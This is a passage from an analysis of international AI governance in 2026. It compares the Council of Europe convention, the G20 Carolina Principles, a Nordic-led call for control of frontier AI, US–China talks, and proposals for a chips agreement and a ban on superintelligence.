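Portfolio offers two explanations for the delay. Domestic approval is slow because it can require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new legislation. Governments may also worry that the Conference of the Parties would gradually create shared expectations and narrow their freedom to regulate, especially if their competitors had not joined.

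The first explanation may be enough. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had the same ratification requirement and took more than two and a half years to enter into force, from November 2001 to July 2004. It now has dozens of parties, including the United States. The AI convention is therefore not yet unusually late, and it may be "expressive" mainly because it is still at an early stage. If the second explanation is true, the prospects for a stronger agreement are worse. A government that hesitates to join a conference that can only make recommendations would surely hesitate longer before giving one the power to lower a compute threshold.

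### Two statements in the same month

In early September 2026, the United States hosted G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said before the meeting that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. The ministers agreed on a statement after two days, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

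The ministers had adopted the Carolina Principles, which are not binding. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes the principles' advice to use "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches" where appropriate, and to add new regulation only for problems those rules cannot address. The principles also advise governments to avoid creating new AI regulators and to consider what would be lost through delays in adopting new products. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that China and Russia also supported the principles. The G20's leaders were due to adopt them formally in December.

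On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that pointed the other way. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories ask for three things:

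1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

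The first request is a little odd because a company can test its own models but cannot require its rivals to test theirs. The second resembles Clause 3 of the example agreement, without the 72-hour deadline. The third is the most ambitious. An institution that could only call a meeting could not stop a training run, but it could tell every government at the same time that a threshold had been crossed. In Weingast's model of self-enforcing constitutions, citizens need this kind of shared signal before they can resist together.

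The statement is still far from a treaty. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list at its launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The EU was the only one of the example agreement's four parties to be represented.

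Several G20 members, including Australia, Canada and Germany, backed both statements within three weeks. A government can just about reconcile them, because the Carolina Principles mainly concern domestic regulators and the call only asks states to "explore" an international body. Neither has much legal effect, but both matter as evidence of what states believe. A lawyer arguing that customary law requires governments to supervise frontier training could cite the call, while an opponent could cite the Carolina Principles, which have the support of the two countries whose practice counts most.

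The UN has the broadest membership of any forum for AI. Its new scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the technology's effects, and governments discuss the findings in a regular global dialogue. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. UN processes are slow but valuable because every country can take part, according to an opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch. The panel can supply facts to treaty negotiators, but it cannot make rules.

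The Security Council could go further, but not over an American veto. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The United States held the same position when the Council discussed AI again a year later.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been more willing to talk to each other than to join broader agreements. On 20 September 2026, senior officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, Washington announced an incident channel and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according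 to The Express Tribune's "China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation" (2026). This small difference in names suggests that the two governments have not yet agreed on what the dialogue covers.

A communication channel between states can lead to a legal duty to share information. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they signed an agreement that required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The agreement took effect on the day they signed it and had no court. Neither side had reason to refuse its terms, because an unexplained explosion could have started a war. A written duty to report AI incidents might work for the same reason. Countries would be most willing to report accidents that threatened the other country, and least willing when a report would reveal how far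 ahead a laboratory was.

The most recent step, an understanding in Shenzhen in November about AI and military decisions, is not written down. It could still be binding, because Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties preserves the legal force of unwritten agreements. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Norway was bound by an oral reply from its foreign minister, who had told a Danish diplomat that Norway would not make difficulties over Greenland.

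The court could rule as it did because the minister had made a note of what he said and both countries accepted its jurisdiction. Neither is likely to be true of an unwritten understanding between Washington and Beijing. If they later disagreed about its content, outsiders would have no text to consult, and domestic officials would have nothing precise to put into orders. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is slightly better because both governments published it, so other states can at least cite it.

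### An agency and an agreement on chips

The academic and campaigning proposals are far more detailed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could grow out of existing policies:

1. National regulators would require companies to announce frontier training runs in advance. Over time they could demand a risk assessment, and eventually approve or refuse each run.
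2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop safeguards, check whether countries followed them, and help to share the technology's benefits.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.
4. A partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States, would carry out frontier training at secure sites.

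None of the four institutions Belfield proposes is a court. The main penalty would be losing access to chips. Governments could stop a company that refused oversight from assembling enough chips to train a frontier model, and other countries could stop selling chips to a government that failed certification. Belfield thinks the leverage would be greater than in the nuclear case, because each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three.

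The proposed chips agreement could give rules some force in national law without relying on direct effect. A government would have to pass and enforce its own legislation to keep its certificate, much as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must, but it would be rewarded immediately for doing so. The agreement would also put pressure on countries that never joined. In these ways it is a more systematic version of the trade limits in the ozone treaty.

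Someone would still have to decide whether a country had earned its certificate, which is close to a legal judgment. If the new agency copied its nuclear model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a board of governments would vote. In September 2005 the IAEA's board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. Iran rejected the finding, but it led to Security Council sanctions. A board can therefore produce something like a verdict, but its members are governments, which vote partly according to their alliances.

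The plan is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States would lead the partnership and supply most of the chip designs, so it could hardly lose access to them. China already faces American export controls, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the partnership. The starting point has also changed, because President Trump revoked the executive order that required American developers to report large training runs.

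Belfield also expects the compute threshold to rise as models grow, so that the rules always cover only the few largest systems and the burden on industry stays low. The annex proposed earlier for the example agreement would lower the threshold instead. The choice depends on whether the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else or in reaching a certain capability. In the second case, a rising threshold would eventually exempt models that once needed a licence. Belfield acknowledges that the approach becomes much less attractive if progress stops depending on ever more computation, or if companies learn to train a model across many scattered sites.

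An article on Völkerrechtsblog compares four designs for an international AI organisation and argues for an intergovernmental one, in which experts and civil society also take part. Governments would find this easier to accept than an independent authority. But the founders would need a voting rule like "consensus minus one" from the start.

### A ban on superintelligence

Other proposals aim to stop AI development before it reaches superintelligence, meaning systems much more capable than humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers such systems an extinction risk, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the verification report discussed earlier, also co-wrote the draft. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition.

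The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the example agreement. It also requires owners of more than about 16 leading chips, or their equivalent, to place them in monitored facilities. At the chip speed assumed earlier for inspections, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so anyone who stayed below the monitoring limit could do little harm with today's methods. The draft also restricts research that could allow dangerous AI to be trained with less compute. That rule would be much harder to verify, because people can develop new training methods without a data centre.

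A technical organisation would inspect the sites and review the thresholds. Under the draft, members rather than judges would respond to serious violations. They would begin with diplomacy and economic pressure. As a last resort, they could sabotage or disable a dangerous project, including one in a country that had never joined.

This goes further than the other proposals in trying to bind states that have not consented, and it conflicts with existing law. A treaty cannot take away a non-member's right not to be attacked. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and a training run is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. The threat of force might deter a small country, but between nuclear powers it would be hard to believe and very dangerous to carry out.

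Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a ban on superintelligence in Persuasion in June 2026. Under his proposal, the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and build an international agreement around that ban. Each member would prevent its development on their own territory, and members would jointly respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The article mentions no court or voting rule, but a longer ControlAI plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), included an International AI Tribunal to settle disputes.

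Miotti mainly argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government, including its own. If all the major powers believed this, the agreement would need little outside enforcement. The Trump administration does not seem to believe it, and the government that thinks it is about to win the race to build this technology may fear it least.

The proposal would also need a test for superintelligence that officials could apply before anyone had built it. The threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is a crude version of such a test. Without a numerical threshold, the United States and China could both sincerely support the ban while classifying their own next models as harmless. A tribunal would help more than sanctions, since the first problem would be disagreement about the facts.

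### The case against a binding treaty

The American government's objection is partly about the harm of delay. The Carolina Principles ask countries to count what they lose when a useful product arrives late. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, told reporters in Chapel Hill that governments should regulate practical rather than hypothetical harm, and that safety is the companies' responsibility. This is a serious objection to broad rules for every use of AI, but a less convincing one to a limit on frontier training, which Belfield thinks would directly affect only five to ten of the largest companies. Since the attack on Hugging Face, the harm is also no longer wholly hypothetical.

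Shortly before the Chapel Hill agreement, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology. A treaty that froze training at today's level could preserve an American lead, and one that relied on chip supplies would depend on American companies and their allies. China's objection is harder to answer than Huang's because it would remain even if both governments agreed about the danger.

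Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp found in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a single international body could gain authority and avoid duplicated work, but might also be slow and brittle. It would have to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that many do. Huw Roberts and colleagues think rivalry between states and the poor performance of existing institutions make a strong new body unlikely. In *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), they favour strengthening the loose network of organisations that already deal with AI.

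The 2020 preparatory study for the Council of Europe convention made a similar argument. It suggested that detailed legal duties might be premature, that states would more readily accept broad principles, and that rigid rules could hold back innovation. The drafters chose broad principles, but the results so far do little to support that choice. Broad principles attracted signatures from the United States and Britain, but neither had ratified the convention by late October 2026, and its exemptions removed most of what an agreement on frontier AI would need to cover.

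Weak agreements can be strengthened later. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer contained almost no limits on chemicals, but governments added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The preamble to the AI convention leaves room for similar additions. Climate negotiators also began with a framework convention, in 1992, but emissions continued to rise for decades. The ozone negotiators had new evidence of severe damage over Antarctica and an industry that could sell substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute for training larger models.

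Miotti argues that waiting is dangerous because better algorithms and smaller hardware could soon make a ban impossible to monitor. The research on verification at least partly supports this, since hidden sites become harder to find as the threshold falls. The objection that a detailed treaty would be premature is therefore much stronger against fixing permanent rules now than against registering chips, reporting incidents and agreeing on how to inspect a data centre. Governments could begin those steps while they still disagreed about the limit.

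### The instruments compared

The table applies the five properties to each instrument. For the proposals, it assumes that governments adopted them roughly as written.

| Instrument | Direct effect | Supremacy | Growth beyond the text | Reach beyond consent | Entrenchment | In place of a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Unlikely, since parties must adopt their own measures | Depends on national law | Recommendations only; every party must accept an amendment | None | Weak, with exit at any time | Negotiation and national oversight bodies |
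| Carolina Principles | None | None | They discourage new bodies | None | None | Nothing |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | None | None | Could lead to a UN institution | None | None | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | None | Through further talks | None | None | Contact between officials |
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | Through national law | Depends on national law | The agency could develop its safeguards | Strong in practice against states that need imported chips | Fairly strong for the same states, weak for the United States | Certification and loss of chips |
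| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Through national bans | Depends on national law | Technical reviews of the thresholds | In practice, through pressure and possibly force | Depends on the United States and China | Inspections and action by members |
| Ban proposed in Persuasion | Through national bans | Depends on national law | Unclear without a definition of superintelligence | In practice, through sanctions | Depends on a shared fear of the technology | Export controls, sanctions and intelligence |
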